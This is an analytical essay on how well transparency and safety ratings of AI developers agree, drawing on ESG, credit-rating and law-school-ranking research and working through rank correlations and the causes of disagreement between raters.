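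For the second edition, the team asked 19 companies to report on their own disclosures and scored the 14 that did. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) that this saved work and reduced the chance of missing information. But it also let companies avoid a bad score by declining. xAI was among the companies that did not submit a report.

In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to write reports. Participation fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. This time the team itself wrote reports on six of the companies that hadn't submitted one, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, because they were too important to leave out.

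For those six, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent built on Claude do the same. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. Experts still had to check the agent's findings, since some only looked relevant. The gaps in the researchers' own searches suggest that the 2023 searches, which people did without an agent, probably missed a good deal too.

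Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because only a company can disclose information that outsiders don't have. But the companies that didn't write reports also seem less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its model weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5.

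### Did companies become less transparent in 2025?

The team announced the third edition in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average had fallen by 17 points, but about 11 of those points came from changes in which companies the team scored. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions fell much less, from an average of 55 to 49:

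| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | -9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | -6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | -2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | -14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | -29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | -37 |

One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in this table fit the published average.

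The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. The third kept only nine of them unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones, and added 55 new ones. The team deliberately made some indicators harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

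Harder indicators could account for all of the remaining six-point fall. Mistral also has a large effect on that figure, since the other eight companies' scores fell by only about two points on average. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from open-weight to closed.

Some companies stopped disclosing specific information, which is better evidence of decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but it disclosed nothing similar for Llama 4 and published no technical report on it. Seven of the nine companies did score lower, but the scores alone are weak evidence of a decline across the industry. The gains by IBM and Writer are easier to trust because the indicators were harder.

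The rise between 2023 and 2024 is also easier to interpret. Neither new indicators nor new companies can explain it, because the indicators were the same and the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average. In 2024, however, companies could for the first time give the team information they had never published.

In early December 2026, Stanford CRFM still listed the 2025 edition as its latest. Wan and colleagues expect a 2026 edition to find more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. That edition would be much more useful for measuring change if the team kept the 2025 indicators.

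### Information companies released because the team asked

In 2024 the 14 companies disclosed 233 pieces of new information, or about 17 each. These added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the rise since 2023. AI21 Labs published its first model card for its flagship, Jurassic-2. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha earned roughly half of their points from new information.

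The total scores overstate how informative some of the new disclosures were. Scores for disclosing how companies treat the workers who produce training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers said they used no outside workers. The other 11 developers averaged 36%.

During the 2025 exchange, companies clarified, corrected or added to their entries on an average of 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by 9.7 points. Wan and colleagues don't separate new facts from corrections, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 233.

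The index shows that new disclosures have improved the evidence on the security of model weights. In the White House study, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this, while 8 of the 13 in the index now describe measures against theft. The two groups of companies differ, so these numbers give only a rough measure of the improvement, but the new disclosures support the White House researchers' view that companies could say more about security. Anthropic and Google both earned the index's point for describing such measures, although they had cited security or commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding other information.

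The team publishes the final reports, so what a company disclosed about an old model stays available. The index evidently can get companies to disclose new information, but some don't disclose the same things again for their next model. In 2024 AI21 Labs (200 to 300 tonnes) and Writer (207 tonnes) both revealed for the first time how much carbon they had emitted in training their flagship models. In 2025 Writer disclosed its emissions again, but AI21 Labs gave no figures for computing power, energy or carbon and pointed instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. Wan and colleagues give several examples of such lapses but don't report how many of the 233 disclosures companies kept up.

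### Disclosure and safety

OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it couldn't detect text written by GPT-4. The disclosure was unflattering but raised OpenAI's score from 48 to 49.

This result is right for an index of disclosure, though it would make no sense in a measure of safety. If companies lost points for admitting weaknesses, they would do better to hide them. OpenAI's admission also gives teachers or election officials a good reason not to rely on the company to identify AI-written text.

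The larger difficulty is the range of subjects the total covers. In 2025, 34 of the 100 points were for upstream information, much of it about data, labour and environmental costs. These subjects matter, but they are poor evidence of whether a developer could stop someone from using its model to build a weapon. IBM earned all 34 of these points and Anthropic earned only 3, though Anthropic earned 43 of the other 66. Publishing the amount of water used in training earns as many points as publishing the results of risk tests. IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic therefore doesn't mean that IBM's models are safer, or even that IBM tells the public more about severe risks.

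Bommasani and colleagues, who created the index, largely accept the objection. They wrote in 2024 that "transparency does not equate to responsibility", and that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or governments press them to change. They also warned that companies can use disclosure to distract from harder questions about their power and conduct. Still, they argue that transparency is a precondition for accountability, and that it can benefit society if outside experts, auditors and the people affected by AI are involved.

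This is a good argument for collecting the information but a weaker one for combining 100 answers into one score, because few people need all of them. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks what companies should publish, for whom, and what decisions it might inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure. A business worried about copyright needs the answers on training data, while a regulator concerned with biological weapons needs those on risk tests and safeguards. Both would learn more from a few of a company's answers than from its score.

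## What ratings of companies in other industries have shown

Ratings of AI developers are only a few years old, but raters have scored other companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct since the 1980s. An ESG rating combines information on subjects such as pollution, working conditions and board independence into a single score, which investors use to choose shares. Researchers have had decades of data to study whether raters agree and whether rated companies improve.

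### Six raters and 924 companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six prominent ESG raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI). The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average correlation was lowest for governance, at 0.30. Another rater scored some of the companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average.

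Two raters can disagree because they include different subjects (scope), judge the same subject by different evidence (measurement) or give it different importance (weight). Suppose rater A gives an invented mining company 70 out of 100 and rater B gives it 40. The table turns A's method into B's one step at a time:

| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: a pollution policy earns 80 and worker safety earns 60, with equal weights | (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 60) | 70 |
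| Measurement: judge pollution by actual spills, which earns only 40 | (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 60) | 50 |
| Weight: count pollution three times as much as safety | (0.75 × 40) + (0.25 × 60) | 45 |
| Scope: add lobbying, which earns 20, as a fifth of the total | (0.8 × 45) + (0.2 × 20) | 40 |

Most of the 30-point gap comes from measurement, though the exact split depends on the order of the steps. If the weights changed first, A's score would rise to 75.

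To separate these effects in real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. If that is right, getting raters to agree on weights would reduce their disagreement very little.

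The split between measurement and scope is less certain. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Berg and colleagues count this as a difference in measurement, but it could equally be a difference in scope, since the raters chose to look at different things. They acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little.

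The raters disagreed even on whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board, which is a matter of public record. Their scores on this had a correlation of just 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with the same rater in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that an analyst who covers a whole company lets a good general impression affect every score. Another is that some raters won't give a good score on a question the company hasn't answered, and a company that skips one question may skip many. Either way, averaging several raters' scores won't remove all the error, because the errors aren't random.

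### Why credit raters agree

Credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, have a correlation of about 0.99 across agencies. Berg and colleagues give two main reasons why they agree more than environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings do. Credit raters all try to predict roughly the same thing, default, while ESG raters must decide for themselves what good conduct means. Credit raters also work from financial accounts, whose standards have converged over a century. ESG reporting is much newer, and companies have often been free to choose what to report.

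Better reporting rules could therefore reduce some of the disagreement between ESG raters. But in a later summary, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to persist, because ESG performance has no single measurable outcome. A credit rater has plainly made a mistake if it gives top ratings to borrowers who then default, but it is much harder to show that an ESG rater has made one.

### What companies do after a bad rating

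The best-known evidence that ratings can improve conduct comes from Chatterji and Toffel's *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). The paper studied several hundred companies and used KLD's decision to start rating many more of them. The companies hadn't chosen when to be rated, which helps to isolate the effect of the rating. Those that got poor environmental ratings later improved their performance more than those that got good ones. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

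*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023), a larger and more recent study, found much less. It followed 3,665 listed American companies through 4,679 changes in their MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020. Investors did react to the changes. Funds with an explicit ESG aim owned on average 13.1% less of a company two years after a downgrade, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. A downgrade also cost shareholders about 2.4% over a year, compared with what they would otherwise have earned.

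Neither upgrades nor downgrades had a detectable effect on companies' investment spending or on how they managed environmental and social issues. Companies improved their governance after a downgrade but tended to let it deteriorate after an upgrade. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel speculate that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial than environmental and social ones.

The funds' small holdings probably help explain this. In September 2020 they typically owned about 0.03% of a company, so a 17% increase in their holdings would amount to roughly 0.005% of its shares. An increase that small would persuade few chief executives to make a change as large as rebuilding a factory.

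### Better reports and better conduct

Companies often find it easier to improve their reporting than their conduct. Until 2020, Refinitiv gave companies half the maximum score for items on which they disclosed nothing. It then began giving no points for missing information and recalculated its old scores. Among the 6,149 companies that Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024) examined in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, scores fell by an average of 7.8 points out of 100, and 86% lost points.

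Only 40% of the companies that lost more than ten points had been publishing sustainability reports, but more than 80% did two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%, and these companies' S&P Global ratings also partly recovered. Kiesel and Schnitzler warn that the trend had started before Refinitiv changed its method, so they can't say how much of it was a response to the change.

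The new method also tended to raise the scores of companies with high carbon emissions, which already had well-established reporting. An investor who assumed that a higher score meant a cleaner company could have mistaken a high emitter for a low one.

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found, using Sustainalytics' monthly data from 2009 to 2019, that when the rater gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. The increase was suspiciously fast, and it was greatest for criteria that measure preparedness, many of which a company can satisfy by drafting a policy, for instance on data privacy or money laundering.

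Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked for better conduct that would explain these gains, but found no sign of fewer scandals over the following year and scant evidence that the companies released fewer toxic chemicals over two years. They think companies were influencing the rater, which sends each company a draft report and asks for its comments. Those comments can correct mistakes, but they also let a company argue for a better score. The effect was stronger among companies with more ESG-minded investors or more sales in Europe, which had more to gain from a good rating.

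### How law schools reacted to rankings

Sociologists use the term "reactivity" for people's tendency to change their behaviour because they are being measured. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder applied the idea to public rankings, drawing on interviews about how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings.

They described two ways in which rankings change what they measure. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a school's rank came from a survey of its reputation, but many respondents knew little about most schools and could be influenced by earlier rankings. A lower rank could also drive away strong applicants and so lower the school's future scores. The second is that rankings turn qualitative differences between schools into numerical ones. For example, a school that specialised in training local public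 defenders would appear only as the school in 80th place.

Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores, which left less for those in financial need, and sent glossy brochures to the people who answered the reputation survey. Some gamed the figures more directly. The ranking used to count only full-time students' test scores, so schools could admit weaker applicants to part-time programmes. *U.S. News* later began to include part-time students.

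Most educators disliked the method used to rank law schools, but *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) explains that they couldn't ignore its effects on applications, alumni and employers. Schools responded to changes in rank with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. Many of these changes meant little. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) concluded that the rankings magnified small, statistically random differences between schools and so helped create real ones.

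These schools responded far more strongly than most companies in the MSCI study. Applicants used the ranking to choose schools, whose income and status depended on those choices. This gave the ranking great influence over schools, but it didn't ensure that they spent their money on better teaching.

### Two indices run in the public interest

Some nonprofits rate companies mainly to help the public. Ranking Digital Rights has scored internet and telecoms companies since 2015 on how well they protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. The Access to Medicine Foundation, based in the Netherlands, has ranked about twenty large drug companies since 2008 on their efforts to get medicines to people in poorer countries. They deal with companies quite differently:

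| | Ranking Digital Rights | Access to Medicine Index |
|---|---|---|
| What companies contribute | Comments on preliminary scores, with links to public documents | Comments on the method, answers to a detailed questionnaire and later clarifications |
| Evidence | Published policies and disclosures | Public sources and companies' own data, some of it confidential |
| What readers can check | Scores and sources for each indicator | The method and a report card on each company, but not all the data behind it |
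| Main funders | Foundations and governments | Foundations and governments, including the Gates Foundation and the British and Dutch governments |
| Changes it can document | New or revised public policies | Plans, licences, pricing and registration of medicines, as well as policies |

Neither takes money from the companies it ranks. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it makes both depend on a small number of donors, whose priorities may change.

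Ranking Digital Rights is easier to check because readers can look up the same documents, but like SaferAI, it judges companies only by what they publish. The Access to Medicine Index gets closer to measuring what companies do, since it can record, for example, whether a drug company has licensed another manufacturer to make a cheap version of a medicine for poorer countries. But readers have to trust that the foundation has checked confidential answers carefully, and a licence doesn't guarantee that any patient gets the medicine.

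Ratings can show that a company changed, but it is harder to show why. In 2020 Apple published a human rights policy, the kind of step that Ranking Digital Rights looks for. Earlier that year, about 40% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting had backed a shareholder proposal on freedom of expression, and campaigners had criticised the company for removing apps in China. An index may have given investors and campaigners useful evidence, but a rise in a company's score doesn't show how much of the change was due to the index and how much to pressure from those groups.

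### Who pays the rater

Credit raters originally sold their ratings to investors. In the 1970s, the large agencies began charging the companies and banks whose debt they rated. This made ratings free to the public, but a company or bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could hire another instead.

Credit rating agencies' conflict of interest was especially serious in the market for mortgage-backed securities, where a few banks brought them a great deal of business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Fees contributed to the agencies' failure, but so did models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. That failure is a good reason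 not to treat agreement between raters as proof of accuracy.

Governments responded by regulating the credit rating agencies more closely. In 2009 the EU required them to register, disclose their methods and stop advising the companies they rated. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office to inspect the rating agencies every year and required them to have stronger internal controls. It also required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that investors would rely less on the ratings. But neither the EU nor the United States abolished the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings, which still dominates.

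Charging investors creates a different conflict of interest. Investors pay MSCI for its ESG ratings and may dislike frequent changes because these can force them to buy and sell shares. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a working paper by Berg, Jess Cornaggia and two colleagues. They used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct companies' scores from 2014 to 2022 as they would have been before MSCI's internal committees reviewed them.

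After committees reviewed the scores, many sat just short of the thresholds at which a company's letter grade would have changed. The scores before review showed no such pattern, which is good evidence that the committees caused it. The committees also made larger adjustments when a company's rating would otherwise have differed from a competing rater's. Some of the agreement between ESG raters may therefore come from one copying another.

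The motive is less clear, because a committee might hold a grade steady to spare customers the cost of trading or because it distrusts a small change in noisy data. Investors lose information in either case. When MSCI allowed a downgrade, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% over the next year, but there was no such fall after a downgrade it suppressed.

ESG raters can have other conflicts of interest. Cornaggia and Cornaggia note that Institutional Shareholder Services has sold advice to companies while producing ESG ratings. They also cite research showing that companies receive higher ratings from a rater that shares their major shareholders.

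An EU regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024, has applied since July 2026. Raters that operate commercially in the EU generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which can fine them. They must publish information about their methods and data sources, manage conflicts of interest and keep their ratings separate from consulting. The regulation doesn't prescribe what they measure or how they weight it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) had argued against standardising ESG ratings, because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and would discourage research into better ones. Raters can still disagree under the EU regulation, but its disclosure rules should make it easier to find out why.

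### When ratings have worked

Ratings have had the clearest effects on conduct where companies were already under some other pressure. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) compared the toxic emissions of companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies it still didn't rate. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that companies cut their emissions after KLD rated them, whatever rating they got, and generally cut them further when KLD had rated more of their competitors. Companies with poor ratings, however, responded to rated competitors differently depending on how much regulation and competition they faced. A rater may achieve more by covering a whole industry than by rating only a few companies, but it can't rely on embarrassment alone to make the worst performers improve.

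It also helps to have a measure of success that the rater doesn't control. American factories must report their toxic releases to the government, so researchers could check whether a company had become cleaner without relying on the company's rating. Researchers can also use such records to test the rater. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that companies with more environmental "concerns" on KLD's list, which reflected past harm, went on to have slightly more pollution and regulatory violations. The "strengths" that KLD listed for good initiatives predicted neither.

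Praise can backfire if the people a company depends on don't value what the rater is praising. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, when corporate philanthropy was more controversial. The companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% immediately after the rater KLD gave them high marks for it.

Finally, a good score has to be harder to fake than to earn. Law schools found it easy to move weaker students into part-time programmes, and companies could draft a new policy within weeks. Raters can close these loopholes by changing their criteria, as *U.S. News* did, or by checking what companies report against inspections, court records and other evidence the companies don't write themselves. Independent evidence is usually better where it exists, because changing the criteria also makes scores harder to compare over time.

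## Where the ratings agree and disagree

Ratings of AI developers differ for some of the same reasons as the ratings investors use, though there is far less data to study. Four ratings give developers an overall score for safety practice or for keeping promises: SaferAI's, AI Lab Watch, the AI Safety Index and the White House study. All four include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI and Microsoft each appear in three.

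| Developer | White House study (evidence to December 2024) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | SaferAI's paper (December 2025, revised March 2026) | AI Safety Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 27% | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 17% | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (all of Google) | 21% | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 5% | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
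| xAI | – | 3% | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3% | 18% | – | – |

The percentages mean different things in different columns. OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study and 17% on AI Lab Watch, but these scores don't conflict. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for things every company did, such as describing what its models can do, while Stein-Perlman asked whether developers were ready for much more dangerous models. It makes more sense to compare how the raters ranked the developers.

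SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and both editions of the Index agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs of developers, leaving out Microsoft. They all rank Anthropic above the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagree on the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI. The White House study adds a fourth disagreement by putting OpenAI one indicator ahead of Anthropic.

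### A rank correlation, step by step

A rank correlation expresses the similarity of two orders as a number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version, the most common, starts with the difference (d) between a developer's ranks in the two ratings. It squares each difference, adds up the squares and adjusts for the number of developers (n):

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

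This table compares SaferAI's paper with each of the two latest editions of the Index:

| Developer | SaferAI rank | Winter 2025 rank | d² | Summer 2026 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

With five developers, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 with the Winter 2025 edition and 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 with the Summer 2026 edition. AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI, 0.8 with the Winter edition and 0.9 with the Summer edition.

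These correlations are higher than the average of 0.54 for ESG raters, but they cover only five developers, while the ESG average came from 924 companies. Five developers can be ranked in only 120 different orders, of which 14 would correlate with SaferAI's at 0.7 or higher, and five at 0.9 or higher. A random ranking would therefore reach at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, and at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

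Small changes in scores can also change the correlation a lot. It rose from 0.7 to 0.9 only because Meta and xAI, which had been 0.07 points apart in the Winter edition, swapped places in the Index. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind two points higher, the correlations would have been 0.9 and 1.0.

An ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves and so reflects the size of the gaps between them, is 0.83 with the Winter edition and 0.87 with the Summer one. Most of the apparent improvement disappears. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the Summer panel judged newer documents, including version 3 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's April 2026 framework, neither of which Stelling and colleagues had scored. The Winter edition is the fairer comparison because it is closer in time to their paper.

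Much of the agreement also comes from the two ends of the list. Without Anthropic and xAI, the correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch falls from 0.7 to −0.5. With only three companies left, that figure is almost meaningless as a statistic, but it shows that the two ratings agree on the best and worst companies and disagree on nearly everything in between.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The ratings disagree most sharply over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score as 20%, perhaps from a slightly different version of the site.

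Meta's lead in SaferAI's paper comes entirely from governance:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Risk treatment | 20 | 27 | −7 |
| Sum of these three | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Risk governance | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Sum of all four | 85 | 81 | +4 |
| Overall (sum ÷ 4) | 21.25 | 20.25 | +1 |

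Meta and Google DeepMind both score poorly on governance, where the median is 20%. Meta ranks higher overall because its governance score, though very low, is slightly above Google DeepMind's. But Google DeepMind would rank above Meta if risk treatment, which covers safeguards, counted for more than about 34% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

Stelling and colleagues explain the order differently. They write that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary language. The frameworks do differ in these ways. Meta scores 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the twelve developers, because its framework describes how a model could lead to each outcome Meta wants to prevent.

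But risk modelling and monitoring don't explain Meta's lead over Google DeepMind very well. Risk modelling is part of risk identification, where Meta is only one point ahead, partly because Google DeepMind covers known risks better. Google DeepMind is the only developer that addresses all four areas SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Monitoring is part of risk treatment, where Google DeepMind is seven points ahead.

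Meta also led Google DeepMind in SaferAI's July 2025 edition, by 22% to 20%, but for nearly the opposite reason. Meta was then 16 points ahead on identification and five points ahead on analysis. Google DeepMind must have been about 13 points ahead on treatment and governance combined for the totals to be so close. Because the reasons for Meta's lead changed so much between editions, the two companies are best treated as tied.

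The 16-point gap on AI Lab Watch is too large to dismiss in the same way. When the difference in each category is multiplied by its weight, Google DeepMind gained about 7.6 points on Meta for risk assessment, which mostly concerns the tests a developer has run, and 3.9 points for safety research. These two categories make up 70% of the gap, and SaferAI gives no credit for either. Google DeepMind had published a lot of research and tested its models for dangerous capabilities, while Meta scored 1% on risk assessment.

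The Index supports this explanation, since the raters nearly agree where they judge roughly the same thing. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six domains, by a full letter or more in four of them. The gap is smallest in Safety Frameworks, the domain closest to what SaferAI rates, where Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other". This is mostly right about these two companies. SaferAI's rating covers what Meta has promised, while Stein-Perlman's covers what it had done by mid-2025. But both published their results as a single percentage for each company, so readers who see only those percentages will reasonably think the two ratings contradict each other.

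### Scope, measurement or weight

Berg and colleagues distinguished between ESG raters that cover different subjects (scope), judge the same subject by different evidence (measurement) or value it differently (weight). This distinction also works reasonably well for ratings of AI developers' safety practice.

| Disagreement | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI puts Meta level with Google DeepMind, and the others put it well behind | Scope | SaferAI leaves out tests and research |
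| AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and the others put it behind | Scope | Safety research supplies nearly three quarters of Google DeepMind's lead |
| Microsoft gets 73% in the White House study and 3% on AI Lab Watch | Scope and measurement | The White House promises cover many ordinary practices, and Stein-Perlman set a much higher standard |
| OpenAI gets two of three points for protecting model weights in the White House study and 0% for security on AI Lab Watch | Measurement | One asks what the company has said about its security, the other whether it is preparing to stop the world's best hackers |
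| The White House study puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and the others put Anthropic first | Scope, measurement and weight | The companies are one indicator apart in one rating and one point apart in another |
| The Winter 2025 Index put xAI ahead of Meta, and the others put it behind | Unclear | The gap was 0.07 points, and reviewers chose their own weights |

Weights alone don't explain why SaferAI scores OpenAI above Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch does the reverse. OpenAI outscores Google DeepMind in all four of SaferAI's dimensions, so no set of weights would reverse their order. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind would still lead if all seven categories counted equally. If Stein-Perlman had left out safety research, that lead would have shrunk from almost four points to about one.

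The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is the main exception, because in SaferAI's paper it depends on how much weight governance gets. In the White House study, a different measurement decision on one indicator could have produced a tie between them. It is safest to conclude that these ratings don't establish which of the two companies is better.

Two ratings of security can rank developers in opposite orders because they measure it differently. Google got one of the three White House points for protecting model weights, fewer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google DeepMind had the highest security score of any developer on AI Lab Watch, at 5%. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover the protection of model weights.

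Differences in scope seem to explain more of the disagreement among these raters than among ESG raters, where Berg and colleagues attributed more of it to measurement than to scope. That would make sense, since SaferAI deliberately reads one kind of document and the Index covers topics ranging from watermarks to military contracts. But there are too few developers to calculate properly how much each factor contributes. The Index is especially hard to break down because its reviewers give one grade per domain and don't publish their weights.

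Grading the same documents with two sets of criteria would be a better test of measurement. Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria would also score well on broader rubrics, such as the one Alaga and colleagues proposed. Several experts could check this by grading the same twelve frameworks with the broader rubric. If the ranking changed much, the difference couldn't be due to scope.

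Ratings also disagree because they are made at different times, a problem the ESG study largely avoided by comparing ratings from a single year. The White House study and the Summer 2026 Index use evidence collected almost 18 months apart. On AI Lab Watch, Anthropic led OpenAI in risk assessment, 44% to 32%. A year later, OpenAI narrowly led the Index's risk assessment domain. The raters may have used different standards, but they were also looking at different models, so the change doesn't prove that either was wrong.

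### How much agreement comes from shared material

Agreement between raters is stronger evidence when they worked independently, but the AI Safety Index draws on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Its Safety Frameworks domain reuses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its Existential Safety domain reuses a list of research by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch. The index's reviewers do their own grading, but its 2025 material on safety frameworks reproduced SaferAI's scores, which may have influenced reviewers who saw them.

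The overlap affects only part of the Index, so it is possible to see what happens without it. This table uses the published letter grades for Summer 2026, converted to numbers:

| Developer | All six domains | Without Safety Frameworks | Without Existential Safety either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.83 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.18 |
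| Meta | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The order stays the same, so shared criteria and data can't fully explain the agreement. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to less than a tenth of a point, so rounding in the letter grades could have created it.

The White House study doesn't draw on the other three, but it has close ties to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wang and colleagues say the index inspired their method, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Raters also use individual findings from one another. For instance, Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI released the model in July 2025 and the next month published a final framework without those thresholds. The finding didn't affect SaferAI's scores, which cover only the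 framework's text.

All four raters depend heavily on what developers publish, so a company can earn higher scores from each of them by writing long system cards and detailed policies. The transparency index is a rough check on how much this could matter, because it also scores disclosure on subjects far removed from catastrophic risk, such as training data and water use. Its 2025 scores put five developers in the same order as AI Lab Watch does: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

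Two random rankings of five companies have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, though anyone who compares enough pairs of ratings will eventually find a close match. The agreement may arise because careful companies are also more open, in which case the ratings are measuring something real, or because raters give companies credit for openness and call it safety. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. More ratings of public documents won't settle which explanation is right, because they would have the same weakness.

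### Testing the models instead

Testing the models directly avoids that weakness, since the tester doesn't need the developer to describe its safeguards. Two organisations published rankings based on such tests in the second half of 2026.

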